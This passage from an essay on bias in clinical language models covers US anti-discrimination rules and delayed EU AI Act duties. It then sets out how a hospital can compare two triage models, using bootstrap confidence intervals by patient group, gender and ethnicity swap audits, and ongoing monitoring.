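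According to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the definition of a tool covers software and also tools that involve no computer, such as a triage flowchart. It includes tools that assess a patient's health, determine eligibility for care or recommend treatment, so it would cover most uses of a clinical language model.

The rule suits calculators better than models that read notes. A kidney formula with a box for race clearly has an input that measures race, whereas a language model reads a note that may include the patient's ethnicity and nearly always includes the gender. A cautious hospital would assume that the duty covers language models too. The cost-based tool that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed had no race input, so a search for such inputs would have missed it, although the general ban on discrimination applies whatever the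 inputs are.

A court has since struck down part of the 2024 rule. The US health department, HHS (2026), announced on 1 June 2026 that the ruling in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* concerned the provisions on gender identity and that the core protections remain in effect. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the court issued its order on 22 October 2025, and the government cannot and will not enforce the provisions the court removed. Section 92.210 was still in the regulations in February 2026, so hospitals still have to look for discrimination by race and sex. The rule probably protects transgender patients less than it did, even though the word "transgender" produced some of the strongest and least justified reactions in van Aken and colleagues' comparison.

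The EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, the EU duties that matter most here, do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date is for a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety certification, which included many medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

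Once the duties apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Their systems will also have to be appropriately accurate and robust, and allow human oversight. The Act uses "robustness" mainly to mean resistance to errors and faults, so a developer could meet that requirement without testing how the model responds when a patient's gender is swapped. Hospitals will have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it. Public hospitals will also have to assess the effect on patients' fundamental rights before they use a triage system. Until the duties take effect, ordinary European law on medical devices and discrimination still applies.

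Neither set of rules would determine whether a hospital should buy X or Y. The hospital could defend either choice if it had looked for the gap, tried to reduce it and recorded its reasons.

### Choosing a model

Before seeing any results, the hospital should decide what the model is for, the threshold at which staff will act, and how much extra weight, if any, it gives to benefits for a disadvantaged group. If it chose the weight afterwards, it could pick one that favors the model it already preferred. It also needs to measure how well current practice serves each group. A model that finds 70% of the illness in a group is better than current practice if doctors now find 60%, but worse if they find 80%.

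The hospital should then run all the candidates on the same recent patients from its own wards, without showing the output to the staff who treat them. Using the same patients removes much of the noise from the comparison. To get a 95% confidence interval for the difference in net benefit between two models, an analyst can draw a random sample of the same size from these patients, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. After the analyst has done this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

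The analyst should repeat this for men and women and for each ethnic group, and report the number of ill patients beside every figure. With 100 ill minority patients, and two models that disagree about 20 of them, the difference in recall has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Having 400 patients would halve it. Many hospitals would need several years of records or a partner hospital to find that many. Those that can't should report the result as uncertain, not as evidence of equality.

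The next step is to run the swap audit with the hospital's own notes, prompts and settings. Doctors should review the patients whose decision changes, without knowing which version of the note produced which decision. They can judge which decision was better and, for past patients, look up what happened. The hospital can then measure the model's reaction to a mention in the same units as its accuracy. Suppose that mentioning a patient's ethnicity makes the model stop flagging 60 minority patients, eight of whom turned out to be ill. The hospital loses eight correct flags, or eight units, and avoids 52 false alarms, worth 5.8 units, so the net loss is 2.2 units. If the eight illnesses are in the records, the minority patients' net benefit already includes this loss. If doctors find further illness that the records missed, the hospital should count that too.

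If one model is clearly better in every group, the hospital should normally choose it and ask the developer to reduce any unjustified reaction to gender or ethnicity mentions, using methods such as editing the notes or retraining. If the confidence interval for the difference in net benefit includes zero and is narrow enough to rule out a difference that matters, the hospital should choose the more robust model. If the interval is wide, the hospital needs data from more patients but may have to decide before it has them. It can then reasonably choose the more robust model, provided that model still responds to changes in the patient's condition.

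X and Y fall into this last group. X's lead of four units could easily be noise, and so could Y's advantage for minority patients. I would lean towards Y on these numbers because, per 1,000 patients, the majority would probably lose one unit and the minority would probably gain five. A hospital with few staff to handle 45 extra false alarms could reasonably decide otherwise.

The test results hold only for the version the hospital tested. A new model version, prompt or admission-note template can change both the model's accuracy and its sensitivity to gender and ethnicity mentions, so the purchase contract should require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available while the hospital repeats the tests. The hospital should also check the results for each group once or twice a year, even if nothing seems to have changed, because the patients and the doctors' habits change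 too. It should decide in advance how bad a group's results must get before it switches the model off for everyone or returns to the previous version.
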